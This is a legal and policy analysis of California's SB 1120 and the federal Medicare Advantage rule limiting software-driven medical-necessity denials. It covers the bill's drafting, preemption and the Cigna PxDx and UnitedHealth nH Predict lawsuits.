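# California's SB 1120 and the federal rules on algorithmic denials in Medicare Advantage

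## Prior authorization and the making of SB 1120

SB 1120, a California law in force since 1 January 2025, prohibits software from denying, delaying or modifying a patient's care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the matter, may decide that a patient does not need the care. Medicare, the federal insurance program for people aged 65 and over and some disabled people, has had a related rule since 1 January 2024. Private Medicare plans must judge each patient individually, whatever software they use. California's legislators had federal guidance on that rule while they worked on SB 1120, and much of the bill's wording follows federal models.

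### How health plans review care

When a doctor orders a scan, a costly drug or a stay in a rehabilitation facility, the patient's health plan often decides for itself whether to pay, a process called utilization review. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making*, a Stanford policy brief by Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026), sorts the forms of review by timing. Prior authorization comes before treatment. Concurrent review comes during it, when the plan checks whether the patient still needs the care, and a plan can also review a claim afterwards. The plan is usually judging medical necessity, which means whether the patient's condition justifies the care under the plan's coverage rules. A plan that covers knee replacements may still refuse one to a patient whose knee, in the reviewer's opinion, does not yet need it.

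Prior authorization helps insurers avoid paying for unnecessary care, which helps keep premiums down. It can also delay treatment, and a wrong denial may leave a patient to pay the bill or go without care. *SB 1120* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis of the bill for a hearing on 2 July 2024, describes both the benefits and the risks. It draws on the Kaiser Family Foundation, a health policy research organization.

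Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that provide Medicare benefits under contract with the federal government, which runs traditional Medicare directly. The federal Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) regulates these plans. California divides the regulation of other private coverage between its Department of Managed Health Care (DMHC) and its Department of Insurance (CDI).

State law already governed utilization review before SB 1120, and CalMatters' *SB 1120* (2024) shows the older provisions alongside the new ones. A plan had five business days to decide an ordinary request, and at most 72 hours if the patient faced an imminent and serious threat to health. It had to explain a denial in writing and give the doctor the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. Only a licensed physician or a competent licensed health professional could deny a request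 as not medically necessary. A patient whose request was denied could ask for an independent medical review by outside clinicians.

Insurers can use software at almost any point in this process. *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, May 2025) reports how 93 insurers answered a survey by 16 state regulators. For individual coverage, 52 companies used, planned to use or were exploring AI to approve prior authorization requests, but only nine were doing so to deny them. Another 26 were interested in AI for deciding whether a service needs authorization, and some had tools that check whether medical records are complete, pull information out of scanned documents or compare a record with clinical criteria. California was not among the 16 states, and the survey covered ordinary medical and student coverage rather than Medicare Advantage, so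 the numbers are a rough guide here.

Software may influence denials more than the low figure suggests. Mello and colleagues point out that a tool that assembles the evidence and writes the summary may give the human reviewer a preconceived idea of the right answer. They also report concern that insurers press reviewers to follow the software's recommendations. In either case, a physician signs the denial, so the insurer can truthfully report that no machine issued it.

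### The bill and its federal sources

Senator Josh Becker, a Democrat from Menlo Park, wrote SB 1120 and introduced it on 13 February 2024. LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2024) lists him as its only author at that time. Senator Susan Rubio later joined as coauthor, and both names appear on the final text that went to the governor, the California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024). The California Medical Association, which represents about 50,000 physicians, sponsored the bill, which in California means that it proposed the bill and argued for it as an outside organization. Senator Melissa Hurtado, who was not an author, voted for the bill when the Senate Health Committee passed it 11 to 0 on 10 April 2024, according to Open States' *Vote on SB 1120* (2024), and again when the full Senate passed it.

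The Senate passed the bill 37 to 0 in May, and the Assembly passed it 76 to 0 on 30 August. The Senate accepted the Assembly's changes the next day, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 28 September.

On 6 February, a week before Becker introduced SB 1120, CMS issued a memo of questions and answers on its new coverage rule for Medicare Advantage. The rule dates from 5 April 2023, according to the law firm DLA Piper's note on the memo, *CMS issues FAQ to Medicare Advantage organizations on new utilization management requirements* (2024). Despite the timing, nothing in the introduced text suggests that the memo prompted the bill. The text added one requirement to the older law, that a licensed physician supervise AI tools whenever a plan used them to inform decisions on requests for care. The amendments of 1 April added the federal material.

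Senate Health Committee staff summarized two federal documents at length in their analysis of the amended bill. The CMS memo allows an algorithm to assist with a coverage decision but not to make the decision from a larger data set instead of the patient's own history. The *Trustworthy AI (TAI) Playbook* (2021), from CMS's parent department, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), sets out six principles for AI. Together, the two documents can account for every software requirement added to the bill on 1 April.

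| Federal guidance, as Senate staff summarized it | SB 1120 as amended on 1 April 2024 |
|---|---|
| CMS memo: plans decide on the individual patient's circumstances | Tools rely on the patient's medical history and individual clinical circumstances, and do not supplant the provider's decision |
| CMS memo: plans check tools for bias and obey federal nondiscrimination law | No direct or indirect discrimination, on a long list of grounds |
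| HHS: fair and impartial application | "fairly and equitably applied" |
| HHS: transparent and explainable data use | "open to inspection", with disclosure in the plan's written policies |
| HHS: responsible and accountable governance; robust and reliable outputs | Policies with accountability for outcomes, reviewed and revised for accuracy and reliability |
| HHS: safe and secure from risks | Protection from risk that may harm the patient |
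| HHS: no use of data beyond its intended and stated use | No use of data beyond its "intended and stated purpose" |

Some of the bill's phrases are closer to the playbook than to the Senate staff's summary of it. The University of California, San Francisco's one-page digest of the playbook, *Short summary of Trustworthy AI Principles* (2024), includes "equitable application" and the opening of algorithms "for inspection". Neither phrase is in the Senate summary, but both have close equivalents in the bill. The drafters probably worked from the playbook or from a digest like this one.

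CMS wrote its memo for Medicare Advantage plans, and HHS wrote its principles for government agencies that use AI themselves, so neither document covered the ordinary California business of the companies that SB 1120 would regulate. Becker's bill turned both into legal duties for health plans and insurers under state law. The sponsor told legislators that the bill "adopts federal guidance". Even the insurers' trade groups said they appreciated that much of the bill "seems to mirror current federal guidelines".

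### The arguments and what they changed

The California Medical Association, which sponsored the bill, mainly argued that insurers' software does not get the checks that clinical software gets. Anna Yap, an emergency physician, testified for the association at the hearing on 10 April. She said the Food and Drug Administration evaluates the AI models that help doctors detect cancer or choose a treatment, while the tools that help insurers decide whether to pay for the treatment have "little independent oversight" (California Medical Association, *CMA bill to ensure health plan use of AI doesn't interfere with...*, 2024). The association added that faulty, outdated or biased data can cause a tool to make errors. Oakland Privacy, which supported the bill, argued that medical findings change and algorithms may lag behind them.

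Legislators heard less about harm to patients in the plans that California regulates. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited two pieces of evidence on algorithmic denials of care, both concerning Medicare Advantage. One was a class action over UnitedHealth's use of an algorithm to deny rehabilitative care, and the other was a June 2024 letter in which members of Congress urged CMS to monitor plans' use of AI. The staff's other examples came from clinical medicine. In one, a model recommended outpatient care for asthmatics with pneumonia because asthmatics in its data had died less often, a result of the extra care they routinely received. These examples make a good case that medical algorithms can go badly wrong, but they provide little evidence about what California's insurers were doing.

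Becker also told the Assembly Health Committee in June that lawsuits accused companies of using AI to deny essential care to "hundreds and thousands of patients", the Mountain View Voice reported. His office had given Senate staff press articles, one of which described physicians who "rubber stamped" a computer's decisions. That example shows why the sponsor distrusted the software, but physicians were already involved in those decisions, so requiring a physician to decide only partly addresses the problem.

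Three trade groups objected to the bill: the Association of California Life and Health Insurance Companies, the California Association of Health Plans and America's Health Insurance Plans. They wrote that plans had used automated tools for years, never in isolation and always with health professionals monitoring them. In April they complained that the bill did not define "supervise" and asked to replace it with "monitor", to match other provisions of the law.

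The amendments of 15 April removed the supervision sentence. According to the Senate Health Committee's staff, it should have been removed on 1 April and had stayed in the bill by mistake, so opponents of the word may not have brought about its removal. The amendments did not substitute "monitor". They required a physician or other competent provider to make any denial, delay or modification based on medical necessity. This is stricter than requiring supervision, since a physician can supervise a tool without looking at a single case. But the new requirement applied only to decisions that went against the patient, whereas the supervision sentence had also covered approvals.

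The main dispute came to be over a requirement in the same paragraph that the person who denied a request have "the same or similar specialty" as the provider who made it. A cardiologist's request, for example, would need a reviewer from cardiology or a similar field. The trade groups objected that existing law already required a competent reviewer, that patients could already take a dispute to independent medical review, and that the clause would only add cost. In 2022 Newsom had vetoed a similar bill, AB 1880, which would have given doctors a reviewer from their own field when they appealed denials of prescription drugs. He said it duplicated independent medical review.

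The Assembly Health Committee's staff had their own reason for recommending that the specialty clause be deleted. Under the clause, a review that used AI would need a specialist, while the same review without AI would not. The committee agreed on 18 June, and the clause was gone from the text two days later. The day after the vote, Senator Josh Becker's office said in a statement, *Assembly Committee Unanimously Approves the Physicians Make Decisions Act*, that the bill had "no opposition". This was premature, since the committee's own analysis included the trade groups' objections, but the committee had just conceded the point those groups cared about most.

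They were right that the existing statute reserved denials for competent professionals, but it did so by restricting which *individual* could deny a request and did not mention software. An insurer could therefore have argued that a program was allowed to deny requests even though a clerk was not, but it would have had a hard time persuading a regulator.

In their letter, the trade groups had asked for the removal of the whole paragraph, not just the specialty clause. That included the part that allowed only physicians and other competent providers to issue denials. The legislature kept that part and made it stricter in August. The 8 July version required a qualified person to make the adverse decision, and the 23 August version also banned the tool itself from denying, delaying or modifying care. This ban, for which the law is now best known, entered the bill about a week before the final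 votes. The August text also forbids a tool to rely solely on a group dataset, which echoes the CMS memo, and requires plans to follow applicable HHS rules and guidance on AI.

One Assembly change replaced the long list of forbidden grounds for discrimination, which had included expected length of life and quality of life, with a general ban on discrimination that violates state or federal law. The change benefited insurers, who had not asked for it in their published letters. By 28 August, Senate staff had no opposition on file from any organization.

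The lasting objection to the bill was its cost. The state's Department of Finance opposed it because the budget had no money set aside for it and because plans would probably pass their share of the cost on in premiums. DMHC first expected to spend about $4.7 million in fiscal year 2025–26. After the June and July amendments, it expected to spend $2.4 million, rising to $3.5 million a year by 2028–29, for work that included checking plans' filings and handling about twenty additional enforcement referrals a year. CDI expected to spend $13,000 in 2025–26. By DMHC's rule of thumb, each extra million dollars could add two cents per enrollee to what full-service plans pay the department, so $3.5 million could add about seven cents.

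## What each rule requires when software helps decide

SB 1120 regulates the software a plan uses, while the 2024 rule applies to the decisions a Medicare Advantage plan makes, with or without software. CMS discusses algorithms in its explanations of the rule rather than in the rule's text.

The binding federal text on medical necessity is 42 CFR § 422.101(b) and (c). Neither paragraph mentions algorithms or AI in the 9 July 2026 version of *Benefits and Beneficiary Protections* in the eCFR, the government's online copy of its regulations. CMS discussed algorithms when it answered public comments in the rule's preamble, published as *Medicare Program; Contract Year 2024 Policy and Technical Changes* (2023), and again in question 2 of its memo, *Frequently Asked Questions related to Coverage Criteria and Utilization Management Requirements* (2024). In both, CMS explains to plans how it reads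 the regulation, but the legal duty comes from the regulation itself.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024) added software requirements to the Health and Safety Code (section 1367.01, subdivision (k)) for plans under DMHC, and nearly identical ones to the Insurance Code for insurers under CDI. These requirements cover any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", so a simple program of if-then rules counts. The statute also requires compliance with "applicable" HHS guidance, but this probably does not extend the CMS memo to ordinary commercial plans, since CMS did not address it to them.

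| | California statute (binding) | Medicare Advantage regulation (binding) | CMS's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | The tool uses the patient's own history and circumstances, and not solely a group dataset | The plan's decision rests on medical history, physician recommendations and clinical notes | A tool may not decide from a larger data set instead of the patient's own information |
| Coverage criteria | The plan's own, consistent with clinical principles | Traditional Medicare's, with internal coverage criteria only to fill gaps | Software may not shift the posted criteria or apply unposted ones |
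| Who decides | A clinician makes any adverse decision, and software may not | A qualified professional reviews an adverse decision before the plan issues it | A prediction alone cannot justify ending post-acute care |
| Disclosure and audit | Written policies cover the tool, and regulators may inspect it | The plan publishes its internal criteria and the evidence for them | CMS may review the evidence inside a decision tool |
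| Penalties | Administrative penalties for each failure; a willful violation by a DMHC plan is a crime | Civil money penalties or loss of the Medicare contract | CMS audits and monitors the criteria that plans apply |

### The data and the criteria

Both rules on data leave room for tools that use only a few facts about the patient. California forbids a tool to rely "solely" on a group dataset, and CMS objects to a tool that uses a larger data set "instead of" the patient's own information. Nearly every predictive tool learns from the records of many patients and then takes in a few facts about the current one. A program that predicts a nursing-facility stay from age, diagnosis and living situation does not rely solely on group data, even if the group's records largely determine the answer. California also requires the tool to use the patient's history and the circumstances the requesting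 provider presents, but only "as applicable" and with no set minimum, so a regulator would have to decide how much individual detail is enough. This matters less in Medicare Advantage, where the duty applies to the plan's final decision. A plan may use a crude tool if whoever makes that decision then considers the clinical notes.

The federal rule is much stricter on coverage criteria. A Medicare Advantage plan must follow Medicare's national coverage determinations, the written decisions of Medicare's local contractors, and the general conditions in traditional Medicare law, including those for skilled nursing, home health and inpatient rehabilitation. It may write internal coverage criteria only where Medicare's are "not fully established". This applies when a provision is too general to apply consistently without further criteria, when a coverage determination expressly allows coverage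 beyond the uses it lists, or when Medicare has no criteria for a service. CMS gives MRI scans as an example of the second situation, because the national policy lists some covered and uncovered uses and leaves the rest to the local contractors' discretion. A plan may write criteria for the rest if it bases them on widely used treatment guidelines or sound clinical studies. A plan that adds criteria to a general provision must also show that their clinical benefits are highly likely to outweigh the harms, including harm from delayed care.

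In the memo, CMS reasoned that posted criteria are "static and unchanging", so plans may not use AI to change them over time, and a predictive tool may not apply criteria that the plan has not made public. That would rule out a system that learns from past decisions and gradually tightens its own threshold, even if each result looked sensible. In response to comments on the rule, CMS also allowed plans to use InterQual and MCG, commercial products that package clinical criteria for plans and hospitals, where internal criteria are permissible. A plan that uses one has to understand the evidence behind the product and publish it, even if the vendor considers the product proprietary.

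California's commercial plans write their own criteria because they have no equivalent of traditional Medicare's coverage rules. These criteria must be consistent with clinical principles, and insurers regulated by the California Department of Insurance must also involve practicing providers and re-evaluate the criteria at least once a year. SB 1120 requires a tool's criteria to meet these older standards. It does not expressly ban software that revises its own criteria, although such a tool might soon depart from the policies the plan filed with the state.

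### Who makes the decision

California's older clinician requirement, subdivision (e) of the statute, restricts only which individuals may deny care. SB 1120 left it unchanged and added paragraph (k)(2), which covers software. The new paragraph also covers delays, which (e) omits. Subdivision (k) expressly includes retrospective review, whereas (e) concerns "requests for authorization", which a plan might distinguish from bills for care already given.

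The most useful addition may be in (k)(2), which requires the clinician to decide "by reviewing and considering" the requesting provider's recommendation, the patient's clinical history and the individual circumstances. Under (e) alone, a plan could have argued that a doctor's name on the denial was enough.

The federal clinician requirement is in a separate section, 42 CFR § 422.566(d), which CMS amended in the 2024 rule. If a plan expects to deny all or part of a request as not medically necessary, a physician or other appropriate health professional must review the decision before the plan issues it. The reviewer needs a current, unrestricted license, expertise in the relevant field of medicine and knowledge of Medicare's coverage criteria, but need not share the treating doctor's specialty. Under § 422.562(a)(4), the plan must also employ a medical director, a physician responsible for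 the clinical accuracy of all its medical-necessity decisions.

The federal rule requires a clinician to review a denial that the plan already expects to issue, so a Medicare Advantage plan's software can apparently draft the denial for the clinician to confirm. California requires the clinician to reach the decision personally, though software may still recommend one. An outsider would find it hard to tell these two processes apart when the clinician agrees with the software.

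Read literally, California's statute would bar software from approving care as well as denying it. The first sentence of (k)(2) bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care. The second reserves any "determination of medical necessity" to clinicians, and an approval is also a determination. A plan therefore could not let software approve a routine scan. Most insurers in the state regulators' survey already used software for such approvals or were considering it.

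DMHC reads the disputed sentence more narrowly. *Newly Enacted Statutes Impacting Health Plans* (Phillips, 2024), a letter from the department's deputy director for plan licensing, required clinicians only for denials, delays and modifications. The rest of the section supports this reading. The disputed sentence refers back to subdivision (e), which is about denials and modifications, and subdivision (d) contemplates approvals by plan personnel without requiring a clinical license. Subdivision (k) also regulates how a tool reaches its "determination", which suggests that a tool can make one. A court could disagree with the department, but a plan that automates approvals is probably safe. The federal rule doesn't raise this question, because § 422.566(d) applies only to decisions that are at least partly adverse.

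A partial approval needs a clinician under both California and federal law. If a doctor asks for 25 days in a nursing facility and the software authorizes 16, the plan has modified the request under California law and made a partly adverse decision under federal law.

### Disclosure, audits and penalties

Medicare Advantage plans must publish more about their criteria than California plans, which must tell their regulator more about their software. A Medicare Advantage plan must post its internal criteria, a summary and list of the evidence, and its reasons for adopting them. In the memo, CMS specified that these must be on a website anyone can read for free. If a plan denies care under an internal criterion, it must state the criterion in the denial notice.

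Each Medicare Advantage plan that uses utilization review must also have a committee that approves its review policies and reconsiders them every year. Most members must be practicing physicians, at least one of whom must be independent of the plan. CMS noted in the preamble that it may examine all aspects of a plan's decision-making, including the evidence in a vendor's product. None of these provisions requires a plan to give CMS a list of its algorithms.

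In a letter, DMHC told plans to explain by 21 March 2025 whether they or their contractors used software in judging medical necessity, how they used it, and which contractors did so. Plans also had to submit their updated review policies and affirm that they would meet each requirement of SB 1120. They did not have to describe the tools of certain nonprofit associations that DMHC had already approved them to use. DMHC may inspect the tools, plans must review them periodically, and the public may request the written policies that describe their use. But neither rule requires the plan to tell a patient that software was used in a particular denial.

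California requires a plan to ensure that its tool "does not directly or indirectly cause harm to the enrollee". This is hard to take literally, because any mistaken recommendation that slowed treatment could violate it, even if a clinician had made the final decision. DMHC's letter repeats the wording without defining harm, so plans have little idea how strictly the department will apply the requirement.

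DMHC's director and the state insurance commissioner can each impose administrative penalties for every failure to comply, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. The section sets no dollar amount for these penalties. DMHC must also check compliance during its periodic onsite surveys of plans. On the federal side, CMS can impose civil money penalties, which plans may contest under the eCFR's *Appeal procedures for Civil Money Penalties*. CMS can also end a plan's contract, without which the company cannot offer Medicare Advantage. The eCFR's *Medicare Contract Determinations and Appeals* covers that step.

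### Day 16 in a nursing facility

Suppose a patient goes from a hospital to a skilled nursing facility after a hip fracture. The plan's software predicted a 16-day stay, and it is now day 16.

If the patient has Medicare Advantage, the plan may make the prediction but cannot end coverage because of it. CMS used nearly the same case in the memo. Before sending a termination notice, the plan must reassess the patient and find that the patient will no longer meet Medicare's level-of-care requirements when coverage ends. Because that finding is adverse, a physician or other qualified professional must review it. The patient can then use a fast-track appeal, in which the plan has the burden of proving that termination is correct and must explain its reasons in detail. If the patient still meets the requirements, the plan must keep paying. It cannot avoid this by approving 16 days at the outset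 and letting the approval lapse, because an approval for a course of treatment must remain valid for as long as the treatment is medically necessary.

Now suppose the patient has a commercial plan under DMHC, and the plan wants to stop paying because the care is no longer medically necessary. A clinician must make that decision after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances, so the plan may not program its software to end coverage on day 16. The plan must notify the treating provider within 24 hours and explain the denial in writing. If the contract covers a fixed number of days and the patient has used them up, SB 1120's clinician requirement does not apply, because the plan is not judging medical necessity.

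Under an older part of the same statute, care that is under way may not stop until the treating doctor has been told of the decision and has agreed to a care plan that suits the patient's medical needs. The federal provisions on ending post-acute care depend on the patient's appeal rather than on the doctor's agreement.

CMS has made clear that Medicare Advantage plans must reassess a patient before ending coverage. California's SB 1120 does not expressly require this, although a clinician who relied on a two-week-old admission record would arguably have failed to consider the patient's "individual clinical circumstances".

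### When a clinician signs without reviewing

Both rules depend on a clinician examining the case. In *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, filed in federal court in California on 24 July 2023, patients allege that Cigna's doctors rejected claims in batches without opening patients' files. The doctors allegedly relied on PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", a system that flags claims where the treatment does not match preset criteria. According to the complaint, they denied more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), the plaintiffs described this as denial "en masse without meaningful medical review".

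The state-law part of the suit rests on subdivision (e), the older clinician requirement. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) described the issue as whether an algorithm can provide the individual review that California law requires, or only a human can. SB 1120 has since required a human for the plans it covers. How much that person has to do is a harder question, which the court may yet answer in this suit.

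Cigna argued in court that it had not used PxDx on some of these patients' claims. Julie Kessel, a Cigna medical officer, swore that the company sends the patient and the provider a separate letter for every PxDx denial, listing the services, the diagnosis codes and the coverage policy. Three of the six plaintiffs had no such letter on file, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, whose claim for an ultrasound Cigna had denied. The plaintiffs offered no contrary evidence. Judge Dale Drozd accepted Cigna's account in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) and held that the three lacked standing to bring the claims about PxDx. Cigna also argued that another plaintiff, Randall Rentsch, had sued too late over a denial from February 2018. These are substantial defenses against particular plaintiffs,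 but they do not establish that doctors read the files of the patients whose claims did go through PxDx.

In his order of 31 March 2025, Drozd dismissed every plaintiff's claim for denied benefits, with permission to amend, as Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reported. But he let at least some plaintiffs go ahead with claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) attributed this to Cigna's own requirement that a human doctor evaluate the need for care.

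Only two named plaintiffs remain, Rentsch and Samantha Dababneh. The parties agreed to drop a third, Abdulhussein Abbas, in a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) dated 12 August. Georgetown Law's online list of the filings, *Kisting-Leung et al v. Cigna Corporation et al*, shows an "order of dismissal" on 13 August, but that order did not end the case. In another *Joint Stipulation* (2026), dated 24 August, the parties reported that they had mostly finished producing documents, including nearly 2.1 million pages from Cigna, and had agreed to coordinate depositions with a similar class action in Connecticut. No court has yet decided whether the allegations about the 1.2-second reviews are true.

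Denials signed by a doctor who never opened the patient's file would be easier to challenge under the newer rules. That doctor has not reviewed and considered the patient's history, as California's (k)(2) requires. In a Medicare Advantage plan, the denial would also lack the review that § 422.566(d) requires, and the plan would have ignored the clinical notes. These violations would be hard to prove because neither rule sets a minimum review time or requires a plan to log which records the reviewer opened or report how often reviewers overrule the software. DMHC and CMS can both request such records where they exist.

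The rules would be harder to apply to a reviewer who spends five minutes reading a software-written summary than to PxDx. That reviewer has considered some information about the patient, but the software selected it. SB 1120 requires the clinician to consider the patient's history but doesn't specify whether a software-written summary is enough, and the federal rule is no clearer.

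## Which health plans each rule reaches

Which rule protects a patient depends on the type of coverage, which the insurer's name often doesn't reveal. One company may sell a commercial plan, a Medicare Advantage plan and a plan in Medi-Cal, California's Medicaid program for people with low incomes, and may also process claims for an employer that pays them itself. SB 1120 applies to the company's commercial plan and may apply to its Medi-Cal plan, but probably doesn't apply to its Medicare Advantage plan or the claims it processes for the employer.

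| Coverage | Main regulator | SB 1120 | The 2024 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial plan licensed by DMHC | DMHC | Applies | Does not apply |
| Health insurance under CDI | CDI | Applies | Does not apply |
| Medi-Cal managed care | California Department of Health Care Services, with DMHC for the plans it licenses | Depends on federal approval | Does not apply |
| Medicare Advantage | CMS, with the state responsible for licensing and solvency | Does not apply, on the likeliest reading | Applies |
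| Traditional Medicare | CMS | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Self-funded employer plan | U.S. Department of Labor | Does not apply | Does not apply |

No type of coverage clearly falls under both rules, and two fall under neither. Traditional Medicare is outside both because the federal government runs it directly, though CMS is piloting AI review there.

DMHC stated on its letterhead in December 2024 that it protects the health care rights of more than 29.8 million Californians. The department gave no breakdown by type of coverage, so the figure does not show how many of them SB 1120 covers.

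### Commercial plans and insurers

SB 1120 applies to health plans regulated by California's Department of Managed Health Care and insurers regulated by its Department of Insurance if they use software to help judge medical necessity. It includes specialized plans, such as dental-only plans. A plan that contracts with a company whose software reviews requests must still ensure that the software meets the law's requirements. Patients have the same protection when a plan delegates review to a medical group and the group issues the denial.

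The California Department of Insurance (CDI) explained its half of the law in *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management*, guidance dated 5 May 2025. The guidance gives insurers less assurance about automated approvals than DMHC's letter gave its plans, because it repeats the statute's broad sentence on determinations of medical necessity without narrowing it to adverse decisions. It would be odd for the same software to be legal in a DMHC plan and illegal in a CDI policy, but an insurer that lets software approve routine scans cannot cite CDI in support.

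### Medi-Cal managed care

The software requirements apply to Medi-Cal plans only if the state obtains "any necessary federal approvals" and the change does not endanger federal funding for the program. The statute does not identify the approvals, and the word "any" leaves open whether the state needs one at all.

Footnote 12 of DMHC's letter of 20 December 2024 probably omits the word "not". In it, Phillips wrote that the Department of Health Care Services, which runs Medi-Cal, had not yet obtained the approvals. "Therefore", the footnote continued, Medi-Cal plans "will be required to demonstrate compliance" until DMHC notified them that the approvals had come through. Read literally, this required plans to comply only while the law's condition was unmet. With "not" restored after "will", the footnote matches the statute, and Medi-Cal plans may wait. A cautious plan might still have filed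 its compliance documents by the March 2025 deadline, because the printed text required it.

The California Department of Health Care Services' *Legislative Summary 2024* (2024) lists Medi-Cal plans and dental managed care plans among those SB 1120 covers if they are licensed under the Knox-Keene Act, the 1975 law that DMHC enforces. It does not mention an approval condition. The omission could mean that the department saw no need for approval, but the SB 1120 entry is only two sentences long and may have left the condition out for brevity. The same document does mention the approval condition for SB 1180, a law on emergency services, so it does not routinely omit such conditions. It is unclear whether the state has since obtained approval or decided that it needs none.

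Medi-Cal patients have some protection in the meantime. The approval condition applies only to the software requirements in subdivision (k), not to the older clinician requirement in subdivision (e). A Medi-Cal plan under DMHC therefore cannot let a clerk deny care as medically unnecessary. But its patients may lack SB 1120's express ban on denial by software, its requirement to review the patient's history before deciding, and its provision for state inspection of the tool.

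### Why SB 1120 probably stops at Medicare Advantage

SB 1120's provisions for DMHC plans do not exempt Medicare Advantage plans. The argument for excluding them rests on DMHC's letter and, more importantly, on federal law.

In the letter's first footnote, Phillips told plans that the year's new laws did not apply to Medicare Advantage plans or employee assistance program plans (employer-paid services such as short-term counseling) "unless specifically indicated below". The SB 1120 entry covers "all plans that conduct utilization management" and names Medi-Cal plans and employee assistance program plans. The natural reading is that Medicare Advantage plans stayed exempt despite the phrase "all plans", because DMHC specifically brought back only one of the two groups it had exempted by default. This is an inference, since the entry does not mention Medicare Advantage, and a letter about compliance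 filings could not settle the law.

Federal law makes the same result likely whatever DMHC intended. Under 42 U.S.C. § 1395w-26(b)(3) (*Establishment of standards*), federal standards for Medicare Advantage "supersede any State law or regulation" with respect to those plans, which is called preemption. The only exceptions are state laws on licensing and on plan solvency, meaning whether the company has enough money to pay claims. CMS's regulation at 42 CFR § 422.402 (*Federal preemption of State law*) has the same rule and exceptions. Until 2003, the statute had a general rule followed by a list of subjects on which federal standards displaced state law, including benefit requirements. Congress then replaced both with the current sentence.

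California could try to defend SB 1120 as a licensing law. The Knox-Keene Act is a licensing statute, and a Medicare Advantage company needs either a state license or the state's certification that it is financially sound, under 42 CFR § 422.400 (2011). But this argument has no obvious limit. A state could put almost any coverage rule into its licensing act and make compliance a condition of keeping the license, and the exception would then defeat the general rule. It makes more sense to confine the exception to laws about who may operate a health plan.

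The federal statute displaces "any" state law with respect to Medicare Advantage plans, not only conflicting laws, and federal standards already govern how the plans review medical necessity. This weakens the state's better argument, which is that some of SB 1120's duties have no federal counterpart. Under that argument, state inspection of a plan's software, for example, might fill a gap rather than contradict a federal standard.

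The California Supreme Court read the clause broadly in *Quishenberry v. UnitedHealthcare* (2023), a suit alleging that a patient had not received the care his Medicare Advantage plan entitled him to. All seven justices agreed that the Medicare Act preempted every claim, including one for elder abuse, according to the lawyer Steven Boranian (2023). The decision came before SB 1120 and did not concern software, but it leaves the law little chance of applying to Medicare Advantage plans. If the Medicare Act preempts a claim about plan care under elder abuse law, which isn't aimed at health plans, it is even more likely to preempt a law that directly regulates how plans review care.

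CMS also takes a broad view of federal preemption. Becker's reported in *CMS* that the agency had sent state insurance departments a memo reminding them that they could not regulate what Medicare Advantage plans pay brokers. UnitedHealthcare was suing Idaho's insurance director over the same subject. Utilization review is closer to federal coverage rules than broker pay is, so CMS would probably object at least as strongly if California enforced SB 1120 against these plans.

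### The nH Predict lawsuit

Medicare Advantage patients can still bring some claims under state law despite preemption. In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, filed in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023, patients and the estates of deceased patients allege that UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth broke the terms of the patients' insurance agreements by using an AI program called nH Predict to deny post-acute care.

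The law firm AGG's *UnitedHealthcare must face state law claims in class action suit* lists claims for breach of contract, insurance bad faith, unfair competition and several other wrongs. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (13 February 2025), Judge John Tunheim allowed only two claims to go ahead. One is that UnitedHealth broke its contract with the patients, and the other is that it violated the duty of good faith implied in every contract, which forbids one party to deprive the other of what the contract promises. Medicare patients must normally finish the program's own appeals before they sue, but Tunheim waived that requirement, as DLA Piper's *Lawsuit over AI usage by Medicare Advantage plans allowed to proceed* (2025) noted.

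The two claims survived because they rest on a promise UnitedHealth made. Its evidence of coverage, the document that sets out a member's benefits, stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. A court doesn't need to apply a state standard for how Medicare Advantage plans should review care to decide whether the company kept that promise. Tunheim later confirmed that the plaintiffs could sue only over breaches of terms in those documents.

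This contractual protection is narrower than SB 1120's would be. It exists only where the insurer has promised that clinicians will decide, and an insurer could reduce its legal exposure by rewording that promise. A California court would not have to follow Tunheim's ruling, although *Quishenberry* does not necessarily conflict with it, because a duty that a plan takes on by contract is different from one that a state imposes.

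UnitedHealth denies the central allegation. It told the court that the plaintiffs' requests for information relied on the "faulty premise" that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. It also asked the court to limit the first stage of evidence-gathering to whether the program had replaced physician medical directors in the named plaintiffs' nursing-facility cases. The court refused because the factual questions about the named plaintiffs and the wider group were too closely connected.

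In its *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (9 March 2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota granted much of the plaintiffs' request. UnitedHealth must produce documents on how nH Predict works, its goals, and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions. It must also produce any projections of post-acute care savings from its purchase of naviHealth, its internal AI Review Board's records on the program, and documents on how it evaluates, pays and disciplines staff who make post-acute care recommendations. The court thought records from before July 2019, when UnitedHealth says it began using nH Predict, could show what changed afterwards.

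The court did not order UnitedHealth to produce nH Predict's source code, data, rules or the medical guidelines behind it. That makes sense in a contract case, where the main question is who made the decisions. But the plaintiffs may find it harder to show why the program made a particular prediction, or whether the prediction was medically sound. UnitedHealth submitted a sworn statement that naviHealth does not use nH Predict for inpatient rehabilitation facilities or long-term acute care hospitals. The plaintiffs had no evidence to the contrary, so the court excluded documents about those facilities, which leaves the suit chiefly about skilled nursing facilities.

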